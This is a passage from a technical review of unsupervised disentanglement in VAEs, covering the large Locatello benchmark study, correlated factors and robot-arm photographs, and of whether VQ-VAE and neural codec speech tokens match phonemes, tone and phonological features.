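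| β-TCVAE | 0.58 | 0.24 | 0.60 |
| SlowVAE | 0.53 | 0.13 | 0.60 |
| PCL | 0.44 | 0.47 | 0.40 |

The pattern lowered the β-VAE's score almost to the plain autoencoder's 0.06, while random noise did not lower it. PCL was unaffected, so the information needed to find the factors was still in the data. The SlowVAE result is the most surprising, because the model's assumption about sparse changes makes the factors identifiable in theory. In practice it apparently relied on the same local structure as the other VAEs. A proof of identifiability applies to the best solution under the assumed model, which training may not reach.

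The results on dSprites are similar but less clear. The β-VAE's score fell from 0.23 to 0.07 with the pattern, but random noise alone reduced it to 0.14, and FactorVAE scored lower with noise than with the pattern. Zietlow and colleagues suggest that noise hides the weaker factors because the images differ so little.

Their experiment shows that a change that adds little variance can move a VAE's axes away from the factors, even when the factors stay the same. They designed the pattern to have this effect, so the experiment does not show that natural data have it too. They left open whether natural data have the convenient structure of the image benchmarks.

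If two speech factors are correlated, the latent axes may mix them. Suppose that standardised pitch (a) and F1 (b) have a correlation of 0.5 across speakers and affect the output equally, in perpendicular directions. The direction of greatest variance is then (a + b)/√2, with variance 1.5, and the other principal direction is (a − b)/√2, with variance 0.5. PCA would therefore choose axes rotated by 45 degrees from pitch and F1, and so would a linear VAE. The dimension with the greater variance would make sense as a rough measure of speaker size, but pitch would be spread over both dimensions.

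## Twelve thousand autoencoders trained on images with known factors

An ordinary VAE tends to align its latent axes with directions of high variance, and in some data sets the factors of variation lie along those directions. Locatello and colleagues tested how reliably this matches latent axes to factors by training more than 12,000 VAEs on images with known factors, in the same 2019 paper as their impossibility theorem.

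### Six methods and seven data sets

One of their data sets, dSprites, contains 737,280 black-and-white images of 64 by 64 pixels. A program drew each image from five known factors: one of three shapes (square, ellipse or heart), one of six sizes, one of 40 orientations, one of 32 horizontal positions and one of 32 vertical positions. Every combination occurs exactly once, so the factors are independent. A researcher can therefore check whether a latent dimension that changes with size stays constant when only the orientation changes.

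Three harder versions of dSprites give the shape a random colour, fill the background with noise, or fill the background with patches of Edvard Munch's painting *The Scream*. The other data sets are Shapes3D, Cars3D (computer-drawn cars seen from different angles) and SmallNORB (images of 50 toys under different lighting and from different angles).

Besides the β-VAE, FactorVAE and β-TCVAE, the study included AnnealedVAE, which gradually raises the capacity of the bottleneck, as Burgess and colleagues had proposed. It also included two versions of DIP-VAE, which directly penalises correlations between latent dimensions. DIP-VAE-I applies this penalty to the encoder's means and DIP-VAE-II to the noisy samples.

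Locatello and colleagues trained 12,600 models, running each method on every data set at six regularisation strengths (for the β-VAE, values of β from 1 to 16), with 50 random seeds at each strength. The seed determines the random parts of training, such as the initial weights. All models had the same network architecture, ten latent dimensions and 300,000 training steps. The researchers used the labels only after training, to compute six disentanglement scores, including the MIG and DCI disentanglement.

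### How much depended on chance

The choice of method explained 37 per cent of the variance in scores, averaged over data sets and metrics. Method and regularisation strength together explained 59 per cent, and the remaining 41 per cent came from the random seed. Two runs with identical settings could therefore differ considerably, and a lucky run with poor settings often beat an unlucky run with good ones.

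The shares vary greatly between data sets. The table averages them over the six scores, in per cent.

| Data set | Method | Strength | Seed |
|---|---|---|---|
| dSprites | 34 | 26 | 40 |
| Color-dSprites | 33 | 31 | 36 |
| Noisy-dSprites | 19 | 13 | 68 |
| Scream-dSprites | 63 | 14 | 23 |
| Shapes3D | 20 | 36 | 44 |
| Cars3D | 24 | 16 | 60 |
| SmallNORB | 65 | 18 | 17 |

On SmallNORB and Scream-dSprites, the choice of method mattered more than everything else combined, so the overall average doesn't apply to every data set. Even so, no method was consistently better than the others across data sets and scores. The share due to strength depends on the range of strengths the experimenters chose.

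### How far the scores agreed

Five of the six scores ranked the models in similar order on dSprites and its coloured and *Scream* versions, and in somewhat similar order on the other data sets. The exception was Modularity, which measures whether each latent dimension carries information about only one factor.

Metrics that agree on average can still differ widely on particular models. In *A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, the extended version of the study, Locatello and colleagues compare two Shapes3D models whose factors look about equally well separated when one latent dimension changes at a time. The first model has the higher MIG, 0.66 against 0.33, but the lower DCI disentanglement, 0.77 against 0.94. The rankings can differ because MIG penalises a factor that is spread over several dimensions and DCI disentanglement does not.

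The method for estimating the relation between dimensions and factors also affects the ranking of models. Locatello and colleagues applied the same scoring formulas to mutual information, decision tree importances and the accuracy of simple classifiers, and often got different rankings of the same models. They recommend the DCI formula, ideally with both mutual information and tree importances.

### Choosing a model without labels

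The large effect of the seed would matter less if researchers could recognise the good runs. But all six disentanglement scores require labelled factors, which someone using an unsupervised method normally lacks. Locatello and colleagues therefore tested whether researchers could instead use quantities that need no labels, such as the reconstruction error, the KL penalty, the full training objective and the total correlation. Some of these correlated with the scores on some data sets, but not consistently.

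The noise in a standard VAE favours some axes over others, so the training objective might have helped match latent dimensions to factors. In this experiment, its effect was too weak or too inconsistent to be useful.

Another option is to find good settings on a labelled data set and reuse them elsewhere. To test this, Locatello and colleagues chose the method and strength that scored best with one seed, used them to train a model with another seed, and compared it with a randomly chosen model. On the same data set and with the same score, the chosen settings did at least as well in 80.7 per cent of trials. This fell to 59.3 per cent on a different data set and to 54.9 per cent when the score changed too. Good settings transferred reliably only between dSprites and its coloured version, and even there they gave no way to tell which seeds had worked.

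### Uncorrelated samples with correlated means

Most of the six methods push the latent dimensions towards independence. As regularisation increased, the total correlation of the noisy latent samples, a measure of dependence between dimensions, generally fell. But it generally rose for the encoder's means, which researchers usually use as the representation after training, except in DIP-VAE-I, which penalises correlated means directly.

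The noise explains how both can happen. It is independent across dimensions, so it adds nothing to the covariance between two dimensions, but it does add to each dimension's variance. Therefore

corr(z_i, z_j) = corr(μ_i, μ_j) · √(s_i s_j),

where s_j is the share of dimension j's variance that comes from its mean μ_j. Suppose that the means of two nearly unused dimensions have a correlation of 0.9 but contribute only 1 per cent of the variance. The samples then have a correlation of 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.009. For two Gaussian variables with correlation ρ, the total correlation is −½ ln(1 − ρ²), which gives 0.83 nats for the means and about 0.00004 for the samples. A penalty on the samples would barely register this dependence.

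Stronger regularisation pushes more dimensions into this nearly unused state. *Revisiting Factorizing Aggregated Posterior in Learning Disentangled Representations* (2020) bounds the total correlation of the samples however the means are distributed, so a low total correlation among the samples does not guarantee a low one among the means. *Unifying Latent Collapse Metrics* (2026) reports that the means of active dimensions had an average absolute correlation of only 0.03 to 0.04, in a β-VAE and in the identifiable VAE. The means of nearly unused dimensions correlated at 0.17 to 0.23 with one another and with the active ones, which suggests that they all carry a weak copy of the same signal. Much of the dependence among means may therefore come from dimensions that a researcher could ignore, though the 2019 study did not separate these from the active ones.

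### Whether separation saves labels

One argument for disentanglement is that a classifier should need fewer labelled examples if each factor already has its own latent dimension. Locatello and colleagues trained classifiers to predict the factors from the latent vectors, using either 100 or 10,000 labelled examples. They divided the accuracy with 100 by the accuracy with 10,000, so a value near 1 means the classifier was almost as accurate with 100 examples as with 10,000.

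Models with higher disentanglement scores did not reliably have higher ratios. The main exception was Shapes3D, where higher MIG and DCI disentanglement scores were associated with better efficiency for tree-based classifiers. On dSprites and its variants, models that separated the factors better allowed more accurate predictions overall, but this could be because their latent vectors contained more information about the factors.

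A model with poor accuracy at both sizes can still score well on this ratio, as some AnnealedVAE models did on Scream-dSprites. The test also covered only predicting the factors themselves. *A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, by the same researchers, points to fairness and abstract visual reasoning as tasks that depend more directly on separation, and cites studies that found benefits there.

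### When the factors are correlated

The factors in the 2019 study's data sets were independent, which is rare outside the laboratory. Träuble, Creager and colleagues (2020), in *On Disentangled Representations Learned from Correlated Data*, give the example of foot length and body height, which are correlated. People can imagine changing one without the other, but a network trained on data from real people might combine them into a single "size" dimension.

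They also proved that correlation between factors can make separating them a disadvantage. A standard VAE draws its latent dimensions independently. If one dimension controlled foot length and another height, the model would generate tall people with tiny feet far more often than they occur in the data. Under the conditions of the proof, a model with an independent prior can match the distribution of correlated data only if its latent dimensions mix the factors. A separated solution therefore fits correlated data worse than a mixed one, whereas with independent factors it is one of many that fit equally well.

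To measure the effect, Träuble and colleagues sampled training images so that two factors, c₁ and c₂, tended to rise together:

p(c₁, c₂) ∝ exp(−(c₁ − αc₂)² / 2σ²).

Here α adjusts for the factors' different ranges, and a smaller σ means a stronger correlation. The researchers trained 2,880 models with the same six methods and measured how hard it was to separate each pair of factors in the latent vector. A higher score means the two factors are more mixed, and the last column gives the median score for the other pairs at the strongest correlation.

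| Correlated pair | σ = 0.2 | σ = 0.4 | σ = 0.7 | Uncorrelated | Other pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapes3D: object size and viewing angle | 0.38 | 0.26 | 0.13 | 0.08 | 0.09 |
| dSprites: orientation and horizontal position | 0.17 | 0.16 | 0.14 | 0.11 | 0.13 |
| MPI3D: two joints of a robot arm | 0.20 | 0.19 | 0.17 | 0.16 | 0.16 |

Correlation increased mixing in all three data sets, but the effect was large only on Shapes3D. There, one latent dimension typically tracked size and viewing angle rising together, and another tracked the smaller differences between them. These are the axes PCA would produce for two correlated factors of equal effect. Scores averaged over all factors tended to hide this mixing because the other factors remained well separated.

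Träuble and colleagues gave one model images of a large object at a small viewing angle, a combination that never occurred in training. The model reconstructed these images well, and their latent vectors extended the grid formed by the training images. The model had therefore represented the two factors along separate directions, but those directions did not line up with the latent axes.

*Disentanglement and Generalization Under Correlation Shifts* (2021) shows that a model cannot place correlated factors in fully independent subspaces, even when every training example is labeled. It proposes that the training objective require only conditional independence, which allows for the correlation between the factors.

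### Photographs of a robot arm

The images in these studies were also mostly computer-drawn. Gondal, Wüthrich and colleagues (2019), in *On the Transfer of Inductive Bias from Simulation to the Real World*, built a closed box in which a robot arm held up a 3D-printed object in front of three cameras. The resulting data set, MPI3D, has 1,036,800 photographs, one for each combination of seven factors: six object colours, six shapes, two sizes, three camera heights, three background colours and 40 positions for each of two joints. The team also made two simulated versions of the scene, one realistic and one deliberately simple.

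The study comparing simulated images with photographs covered 270 models, trained with the six methods from the 12,000-model study. Models trained on simulated images did poorly on the photographs, but the choice of method and regularisation strength transferred much better. The settings that worked best on the realistic simulation produced a better model of the photographs than a random choice 72 per cent of the time, and those that worked best on the simple simulation did so 78 per cent of the time. The closest figure in the 12,000-model study is 54.9 per cent, but its data sets showed different scenes, while these simulations copied the photographed scene.

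Some of the best models separated camera height, background colour, object size and the arm's movements, though imperfectly. They did poorly at distinguishing similar shapes, such as the pyramid and the cone, and similar colours, such as olive and brown. Gondal and colleagues suggest that these factors change too few pixels to matter much for reconstruction. This fits the view that VAEs tend to encode whatever produces the most variance, whether or not people consider it important. The photographs are real, but the experimenters chose the factors and made them independent, so the test is easier than one using ordinary photographs.

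### Results from 2025 and 2026

Newer methods have higher reported scores on these benchmarks, although often for a different kind of latent representation. In *Disentangled Representation Learning via Flow Matching*, Chi, Liu and colleagues (2026) train a network that gradually turns noise into a compressed image. The process is guided by a set of learned vectors, each meant to represent one factor, and a penalty discourages their contributions from overlapping. They report higher disentanglement scores than earlier methods on Cars3D, Shapes3D and the simple MPI3D simulation. Each factor has a whole vector in this model, so the result does not show that single latent dimensions match factors. The older methods were still close in their comparison, with FactorVAE scoring 0.906 ± 0.052 and β-TCVAE 0.855 ± 0.082 on the same measure on Cars3D.

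*Operationalizing Quantized Disentanglement* (2025) presents Cliff, a method that relies on abrupt jumps in the probability density of the factors and guarantees recovery of only the interval in which each factor's value lies. Its completeness and informativeness scores on Shapes3D were modest, as one would expect from this weaker guarantee.

For image sequences, *Disentanglement Beyond Static vs. Dynamic* (2025) compares methods on several factors at once. On the Sprites data set, the VAE and the β-VAE both scored 0.07 on a DCI measure of modularity, while the best method scored 0.43. The researchers computed these scores with labels from a vision-language model, a network that can describe images in words. Using these labels instead of the true ones changed the scores but left the ranking of the methods almost the same.

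### The case for a less negative reading

The 2019 study shows that unsupervised training is unreliable, though some runs did separate the factors well. The study tested only one convolutional architecture, with ten latent dimensions and a fixed set of regularization strengths for each method. Locatello and colleagues acknowledge that particular methods might have done better with other settings.

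A small number of labels can also undo much of the mixing. On Shapes3D, Träuble and colleagues took models that had already mixed size and viewing angle and used 100 labelled images to fit a linear correction to the two affected dimensions. The mixing score fell from 0.38 to 0.17 at the strongest correlation and from 0.26 to 0.10 at the next strongest. Using 100 times as many labels brought almost no further improvement. The correction worked less well for factors without a natural order, such as colour, or when the mixing involved other dimensions.

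They then trained models on pairs of images that differed in one factor, without labels for which factor had changed. These models often reached a perfect DCI disentanglement score even when the factors were strongly correlated. Video or sound could supply similar pairs if only one factor changes between neighbouring moments.

Better inductive biases may make results less dependent on the seed. Galperin and Köthe (2026), in *From Core to Detail*, trained normalizing flows with a penalty that favours perpendicular effects on the output. On photographs of celebrities' faces, up to 150 latent features reappeared across training runs with different seeds, compared with at most 16 for tuned versions of the β-VAE and none for ordinary flows. But nobody knows the true factors of these photographs, so the experiment could not test whether the reproducible features match them.

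Reproducibility might also help researchers choose a model without labels. In their commentary on the study, Locatello and colleagues mention a 2019 proposal by Duan and colleagues to select models by their stability. But a bias can lead every run to the same wrong axes, as the correlated Shapes3D images illustrate. Stability alone would not reveal this error, but labels would if someone already knew which factors to label.

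## Discrete codes that track phonemes in WaveNet autoencoders

One set of factors in speech is already known, because linguists divide English into about 40 phonemes. A VQ-VAE represents each short stretch of sound with a single code, so researchers can check whether the codes correspond to phonemes.

In 2017, van den Oord and colleagues compared the discrete codes of a WaveNet autoencoder with phonemes. Their model had 128 codes and produced one every 40 milliseconds. They assigned each code to whichever of 41 phonemes it most often accompanied, and these assignments were correct 49.3 per cent of the time. Always guessing the most common phoneme would have been correct 7.2 per cent of the time. This is a strong result for a network trained without transcripts. It may understate the match, because the meaning of a code can depend on the codes before it, which a fixed assignment ignores.

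In 2019, Chorowski and colleagues, including van den Oord, investigated why the codes followed phonemes and not some other property of the sound, a question the 49.3 per cent accuracy left open. They varied the parts of the model one at a time.

### A decoder with three inputs

The encoder has nine layers and usually produces a latent vector every 20 or 40 milliseconds, each based on 0.16 to 0.3 seconds of sound. The decoder is a WaveNet, a network that generates a waveform one sample at a time, with 16,000 samples for each second of audio. It predicts each sample from the latent vectors, a speaker label and the previous samples.

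The latent vectors therefore only need to supply what the other two inputs lack. The earlier samples provide fine detail of the sound, and the label provides the voice. Neither determines which speech sound comes next, so a narrow bottleneck should favour phonetic content.

Two experiments support this explanation. Removing the speaker label lowered phoneme accuracy by 3 percentage points. Chorowski and colleagues also varied how much of the earlier waveform the decoder could use. With less than about 10 milliseconds, a probe on the latent signal identified the speaker's gender almost 80 per cent of the time and the phoneme 55 per cent of the time. With more, gender accuracy fell to about 60 per cent and phoneme accuracy peaked near 65 per cent. One likely reason is that the vocal folds take 5 to 10 milliseconds per cycle in most adult voices, so a decoder that receives a full cycle can continue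 the pitch without getting it from the latent signal.

Phonemes usually last longer than one latent vector, so Chorowski and colleagues wanted codes that stay constant within a phoneme and change at its boundary. They first penalised differences between neighbouring latent vectors, but the encoder then produced the same vector for every sound. They then used time-jitter, which randomly replaces some latent vectors with a neighbour during training. The decoder can't rely on the exact position of any code, so each code has to remain useful one step earlier or later. With 256 codes, jitter raised phoneme accuracy from 52.5 to 56.2 per cent at 25 codes per second, and from 46.5 to 56.1 per cent at 50 codes per second.

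In *Transformer VQ-VAE for Unsupervised Unit Discovery and Speech Synthesis*, Tjandra, Sakti and Nakamura (2020) found smaller gains from jitter in a different network. They also made the smoothness penalty work by giving it a very small weight, and got their best results by combining it with jitter.

### What each bottleneck kept

Chorowski and colleagues compared the bottlenecks of a plain autoencoder, a VAE and a VQ-VAE. They trained probes to predict the phoneme, the speaker and the speaker's gender from the latent vectors before and after each bottleneck.

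Before the bottleneck, the probes identified the phoneme in more than 70 per cent of frames in all three models. After it, accuracy was 50 to 60 per cent for both the plain autoencoder and the VQ-VAE. The plain autoencoder also kept much of the information about the speaker, but with the VQ-VAE, speaker identification fell to almost zero and gender accuracy to about 50 per cent, which is chance level. Most of this loss occurred at the step that replaces each vector with its nearest codebook entry. The VAE lost information more evenly, with phoneme predictions less accurate than the VQ-VAE's and gender predictions more accurate.

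The researchers measured these accuracies on the same recordings they used to train the probes, so the phoneme accuracies are probably higher than they would be on new recordings. The failure to identify speakers is more convincing, because the probes failed even on their training recordings.

However, *Vector-quantized neural networks for acoustic unit discovery in the ZeroSpeech 2020 challenge* (van Niekerk, Nortje and Kamper, 2020) reports much more speaker information in a similar model, a VQ-VAE with 512 codes trained on over 100 speakers. A probe identified the speaker 98.8 per cent of the time before quantisation and 65.8 per cent afterwards. The encoder received spectrograms, which contain more information about the voice than MFCCs do. The probes also differed. Chorowski and colleagues averaged the latent vectors over a recording before classifying it, while van Niekerk and colleagues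 passed each vector through a nonlinear layer before averaging. Van Niekerk's probe could therefore respond to how often each code occurred, which may differ between speakers even if no single code reveals the voice.

The VQ-VAE separated phonemes from voices better than the VAE did. Chorowski and colleagues left open whether this was because its codes are discrete or because they contain no random noise, unlike the VAE's samples.

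### Many codes for each phoneme

Chorowski and colleagues trained VQ-VAEs on 460 hours of English audiobooks to test whether single codes match phonemes. They assigned each code to a phoneme using one small labelled set and tested the assignments on another. The last column shows the number of codes divided by the number of phonemes, 41.

| Codes | Frames with the correct phoneme | Codes per phoneme |
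|---|---|---|
| 256 | 58.6% | 6 |
| 1,024 | 61.9% | 25 |
| 4,096 | 63.8% | 100 |
| 32,768 | 64.5% | 800 |

Labelling every frame as silence, the most common category, would be correct 16 per cent of the time. A network with the same encoder design, trained with phoneme labels on the full 460 hours, reached 80 per cent. The 256-code model's accuracy was about two thirds of the way from the first figure to the second, although it used labels only to name its codes. Using 128 times as many codes raised accuracy by only 5.9 percentage points.

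A code therefore often indicates the phoneme, but the same phoneme can have several codes, which probably represent its variants. For example, the "k" in "key" differs from the "k" in "cool" because the tongue and lips are already moving towards the vowel. Speech recognition systems have long used separate units for such variants. The system that Chorowski and colleagues used to align their transcripts had 5,760 of these units, roughly the codebook size at which their gains levelled off.

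The codes also carry more information than a phonetic transcript. Van Niekerk and colleagues cite about 39 bits per second for transcripts, while their own 512-code VQ-VAE used 412. The smallest model in the table can transmit 8 bits 25 times a second, or 200 bits per second. The extra bits could describe phoneme variants, timing or the voice.

Chorowski and colleagues considered it impractical to give each code in the largest codebooks its own meaning. They suggested that a small set of units with continuous adjustments might describe speech better.

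### Testing contrasts without naming the codes

The ABX test measures whether a representation separates phonemes without assigning any code to a phoneme. In a typical trial, A and X are two recordings of "beg" and B is a recording of "bag". The test aligns the recordings in time, measures the distance d between their latent sequences, and counts an error if X is closer to B than to A:

error rate = P[d(A, X) > d(B, X)].

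Random distances would give an error rate of 50 per cent. The software paper *fastabx* (2025) describes the standard version as a test of phonemes in which the neighbouring sounds stay the same. A, B and X can all come from one speaker, or X can come from a different speaker than A and B. The across-speaker version is harder because two recordings of one voice may be close together even if they contain different vowels.

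ABX requires labels to select recordings but trains no probe, so a powerful probe cannot inflate the score. A low error rate shows that different phonemes are separated in latent space, but not that each phoneme has its own code.

ABX became the main measure in the Zero Resource Speech Challenges, competitions that began in 2015. According to the review *Self-Supervised Speech Representation Learning* (2022), these competitions encourage methods that discover linguistic units from audio alone. Such methods could help with languages that have few written records. On the English and French data of the 2017 challenge, Chorowski and colleagues achieved lower error rates than the winning entry.

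### How much came from the input format

Chorowski and colleagues trained 256-code models on three input formats to measure how much they gained from MFCCs, which discard most of the pitch. The table gives phoneme accuracy after 200,000 training steps.

| Encoder input | Without time-jitter | With time-jitter |
|---|---|---|
| MFCCs | 52.5% | 56.2% |
| Spectrogram | 50.1% | 53.6% |
| Raw waveform | 37.6% | 48.1% |

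MFCCs gave accuracy 15 points higher than raw waveforms without jitter, a much larger difference than the 5.9 points from using 128 times as many codes. Jitter reduced the gap between MFCCs and waveforms to 8 points. Spectrograms did almost as well as MFCCs, so removing pitch explains only a small part of the MFCCs' advantage over waveforms.

Tjandra and colleagues found a much larger difference between MFCCs and spectrograms. With 128 codes, their across-speaker ABX error on English was 21.9 per cent with MFCCs and 33.8 per cent with spectrograms.

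The input can also account for much of a good ABX score. In *Unsupervised acoustic unit discovery for speech synthesis using discrete latent-variable neural networks*, Eloff, Nortje and colleagues (2019) compared their VQ-VAE with its input, unprocessed MFCCs. The ABX error rate was 22.7 per cent for the MFCCs, 28.6 per cent for the VQ-VAE's codes and 22.1 per cent for the spectrum rebuilt by the decoder. The codes were much more compact than the hand-designed MFCCs but separated phonemes less well.

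Eloff and colleagues also found that giving the decoder a speaker label reduced the error of its output from 26.0 to 22.1 per cent, which they interpret as evidence of better codes. But part of the gain may arise because the decoder can then rebuild all recordings in one voice, which makes different speakers easier to compare. The 3-point loss that Chorowski and colleagues found is stronger evidence because they measured it on the latent representation, not on rebuilt speech.

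An encoder can also improve on its input. On the English test from the same challenge, van Niekerk and colleagues reduced the error from 27.0 per cent for spectrograms to 14.0 per cent for their codes. They trained the encoder together with a decoder that predicts each waveform sample from earlier ones, whereas Eloff and colleagues reconstructed only the spectrum. Phoneme-like codes therefore do not depend on MFCCs, though MFCCs compensate for weaknesses elsewhere in the design.

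The type of input also affects which phonetic contrasts the codes capture. Phoneticians classify consonants by place of articulation (where the vocal tract narrows, such as at the lips) and manner of articulation (how the air passes, such as in a burst or through the nose). Georges, Schwartz and Hueber (2022), in *Self-supervised speech unit discovery from articulatory and acoustic features using VQ-VAE*, trained some VQ-VAEs on sound and others on the movements of sensors attached to the tongue, lips and jaw. The models trained on sound were better at separating consonants by manner, and those trained on movements were better at separating them by place. Both kinds of model had 64 codes and the same type of network, and the sound and movements were recorded at the same time, so the difference comes from which contrasts produce large changes in each kind of data.

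### Mandarin and the loss of tone

Mandarin uses pitch to distinguish words. The syllable "ma" can mean "mother" or "horse", depending on its tone. A model that treats pitch as a detail of the speaker's voice should therefore lose information that matters more in Mandarin than in English.

Chorowski and colleagues used the same settings for all three languages of the 2017 challenge. The table gives across-speaker ABX error rates, in per cent, for 10-second test files.

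| Representation | English | French | Mandarin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Challenge baseline | 23.4 | 25.5 | 21.3 |
| VQ-VAE, before quantisation | 9.0 | 11.6 | 10.6 |
| VQ-VAE, codes | 8.8 | 11.0 | 11.4 |
| VQ-VAE, neighbouring codes combined | 8.0 | 10.8 | 11.7 |
| Challenge winner | 8.7 | 11.7 | 7.4 |

Quantisation slightly improved the results for English and French but made them worse for Mandarin. It could have removed tone along with the voice, but other explanations are possible. The Mandarin training set contained only 2.4 hours of speech, against 45 for English and 24 for French, and the MFCC input had already removed most of the pitch. Training on all three languages together provided more data and reduced the Mandarin error, but quantisation still increased it, from 8.5 to 9.7 per cent.

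Later experiments tested quantisation separately from the input format and the amount of data. In *Lexical Tone is Hard to Quantize*, Osakuade and King (2026) probed continuous features from large speech models, which take waveforms as input. They tested for vowel identity and tone before and after replacing each feature vector with the nearest of 500 cluster centres. On a scale from 0 to 1, the Mandarin vowel score stayed at 0.99, while the tone score fell from 0.94 to 0.70. In Yorùbá, a West African tone language, the score for vowels fell from 0.97 to 0.95 and for tone from 0.92 to 0.77.

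Osakuade and King suggest that vowel differences account for much more of the variance in these features than tone differences do. A method that minimises distance to the nearest centre will then use most of its centres to distinguish vowels. VAEs similarly favour directions of high variance.

They tested this explanation by clustering in two stages. They grouped the average features of each vowel into 50 clusters, subtracted the cluster centres from the original features, and then divided what remained into 450 clusters. This raised the tone score to 0.79 for Mandarin and 0.83 for Yorùbá with the same total of 500 clusters. The improvement fits their explanation, but the method requires the start and end times of each vowel, which they determined from transcripts.

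*Do Discrete Self-Supervised Representations of Speech Capture Tone Distinctions?* (2024) reports that multilingual and Mandarin speech models capture tone only modestly better than an English one, and concludes that researchers should improve the discretisation rather than change the training language.

The codes of a VQ-VAE can preserve tone, though not necessarily separately from the syllable. *Improved Prosody from Learned F0 Codebook Representations for VQ-VAE Speech Waveform Reconstruction* (2020) describes a model with an additional codebook for f0. For one Mandarin speaker, the extra codebook made the pitch more accurate but left the estimated speech quality unchanged at 4.4 out of 5. The paper's explanation is that a single code can represent a syllable together with its tone.

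### From rebuilding speech to predicting it

An autoencoder must encode everything that affects its output, including details unrelated to phonemes. From about 2020, many researchers instead trained networks to predict missing or future segments of speech audio.

Van Niekerk and colleagues compared a VQ-VAE with a predictive model, VQ-CPC, using codebooks of the same size. VQ-CPC has an encoder and a codebook but no decoder. It reads the codes so far and must pick the true future code from a set that includes 17 wrong ones. Its ABX error on English was 13.4 per cent, slightly better than the VQ-VAE's 14.0 per cent. A probe identified the speaker from VQ-CPC's codes 47.4 per cent of the time, compared with 65.8 per cent for the VQ-VAE's.

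This result depended on where the wrong codes came from. In the successful version, they came from the same speaker as the true code, so the network could not use the voice to tell them apart. When van Niekerk and colleagues drew the wrong codes from a mix of speakers, the ABX error rose to 36.2 per cent and speaker identification to 80.3 per cent. The network could now find the true code partly by recognising the voice, so it learned codes that described the voice. The recordings and the network were the same in both cases, so this is a clear example of an inductive bias determining which factor the codes follow.

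*HuBERT* (2021) introduced a widely used speech model. The researchers sorted the MFCCs of 960 hours of English into 100 clusters, then hid parts of each recording and trained the network to predict the cluster labels of the hidden frames. For the next round of training, they replaced these labels with 500 clusters of the network's own features. HuBERT learns without transcripts, but its first targets underrepresent pitch because they come from MFCCs.

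The competitions also changed, and in *The Zero Resource Speech Challenge 2021* (2021) participants had to learn a language model directly from audio. The baseline systems combined a predictive speech model with clustering instead of using an autoencoder.

### Phonemes in neural codec tokens

Autoencoders remain important in speech technology as neural codecs, which compress audio into discrete codes called tokens. Language models can process or generate speech as token sequences. Most codecs use several codebooks in turn. The first gives a rough approximation of the encoder's output, the second encodes the remaining error, and so on.

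Researchers often measure the match between tokens and phonemes by phone-normalised mutual information (PNMI), which the HuBERT paper defines as

PNMI = 1 − H(phoneme | token) / H(phoneme).

H is again the entropy, and H(phoneme | token) is the uncertainty about the phoneme that remains once the token is known. PNMI is 0 if tokens carry no information about phonemes and 1 if each token determines the phoneme.

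Saloev, Ballier and Pacquetet (2026), in *Probing the phon*, representations of the Mimi codebooks*, compare several published values for English. The first codebook of EnCodec, a codec trained only to compress and rebuild audio, scores 0.28, while 500 clusters of HuBERT features score 0.43. SpeechTokenizer, a codec whose first codebook was trained to imitate HuBERT's features, scores 0.71. The first codebook of the codec Mimi, trained to imitate a similar model, WavLM, scores 0.84 in their own measurements. The two codecs that match phonemes most closely were both trained to imitate a predictive model.

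Mimi's score is not directly comparable with the others, because Saloev and colleagues used only two sentences, each read by more than 50 people. In such a small sample, a token can identify a phoneme just by marking a place in the sentence. When they shuffled the tokens, PNMI was still 0.22 for one sentence and 0.29 for the other.

Saloev and colleagues' comparison of the two sentences suggests that this problem is serious. They measured how much each phoneme's tokens differed between the sentences, on a scale from 0 for identical distributions to 0.69 for no overlap. The average over 15 phonemes was 0.61, compared with 0.14 when they mixed the sentences at random. For "s" the value was 0.69, so the tokens that accompanied "s" in one sentence almost never did so in the other. A dictionary of tokens made from one sentence would therefore often fail on the other. Chorowski and colleagues,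 by contrast, had tested their assignments on new recordings. Even within a sentence, each phoneme had about six competing tokens. Saloev and colleagues conclude that Mimi's tokens represent variants of phonemes in context.

Mimi's tokens also last 80 milliseconds, about as long as an average phoneme in these recordings, so many tokens cover parts of two or more phonemes. Saloev and colleagues argue that this makes ABX unsuitable for Mimi, because neighbouring sounds affect the result.

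A codec's token sequences can contain phonetic information even when single tokens do not match phonetic units. Sadok, Hauret and Bavu (2025), in *Bringing Interpretability to Neural Audio Codecs*, compared tokens with 100 HuBERT units. In BigCodec, which has one large codebook and is not trained to imitate a speech model, a token occurred with its most closely associated HuBERT unit only 8 per cent of the time on average. But a network given whole sequences of BigCodec tokens predicted the correct unit 74 per cent of the time.

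Engineers often describe Mimi's first codebook and tokens from models such as HuBERT as "semantic". Shi, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Speech Codec Probing from Semantic and Phonetic Perspectives*, tested this description on four codecs, including EnCodec and Mimi, by comparing pairs of words. Words that sound alike, such as "accept" and "except", were closer together than words with similar meanings, such as "big" and "large". The codec features also correlated with the shape of the vocal tract in MRI recordings of people speaking. In Mimi, this correlation remained substantial without the first codebook. Saloev and colleagues also found PNMI values of 0.56 to 0.67 in Mimi's other seven codebooks, so its phonetic content extends beyond the codebook designed for it.

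To test whether the decoder uses the first codebook, Saloev and colleagues replaced all the codebook's tokens with a single constant token and ran a speech recogniser on the output. The word error rate rose from 49 per cent with ordinary Mimi compression to 70 per cent. Replacing one token had no effect. The test used only eight sentences from one speaker. The error rate on the original recordings was 19 per cent, so ordinary compression added more errors than replacing the first codebook's tokens did.

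## Phonological features in binary autoencoders and in generative adversarial networks

Linguists break phonemes down into distinctive features, properties that a speech sound either has or lacks. One is voicing, the vibration of the vocal folds, which alone distinguishes the first sounds of "sap" and "zap" and also distinguishes "p" from "b" and "t" from "d". Another is nasality, the escape of air through the nose, which "m" and "n" share. Different phonemes can share a feature, so "b" has the same voicing as "d" and the same closed lips as "p".

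Features allow linguists to state a rule once for a whole class of sounds. For example, English speakers release the voiceless stops "p", "t" and "k" with a puff of air, called aspiration, at the start of a word such as "pit", but not after an "s", as in "spit". A latent vector could also represent sounds by their features. If each latent dimension held one feature, the vectors for "p" and "b" would differ only in the voicing dimension. Matching the codes of a VQ-VAE to phonemes can't reveal this structure, because it treats each code as a separate label.

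### An eight-bit code for speech sounds

In *Measuring the Perceptual Availability of Phonological Features During Language Acquisition*, Shain and Elsner (2019) used an autoencoder to estimate how much of the phonological feature system an infant could learn from sound alone. Adults use the words they know to recognize phonemes, and often fail to notice when a noise hides one. Infants know few words, so the sound itself must give them some evidence of the phoneme categories.

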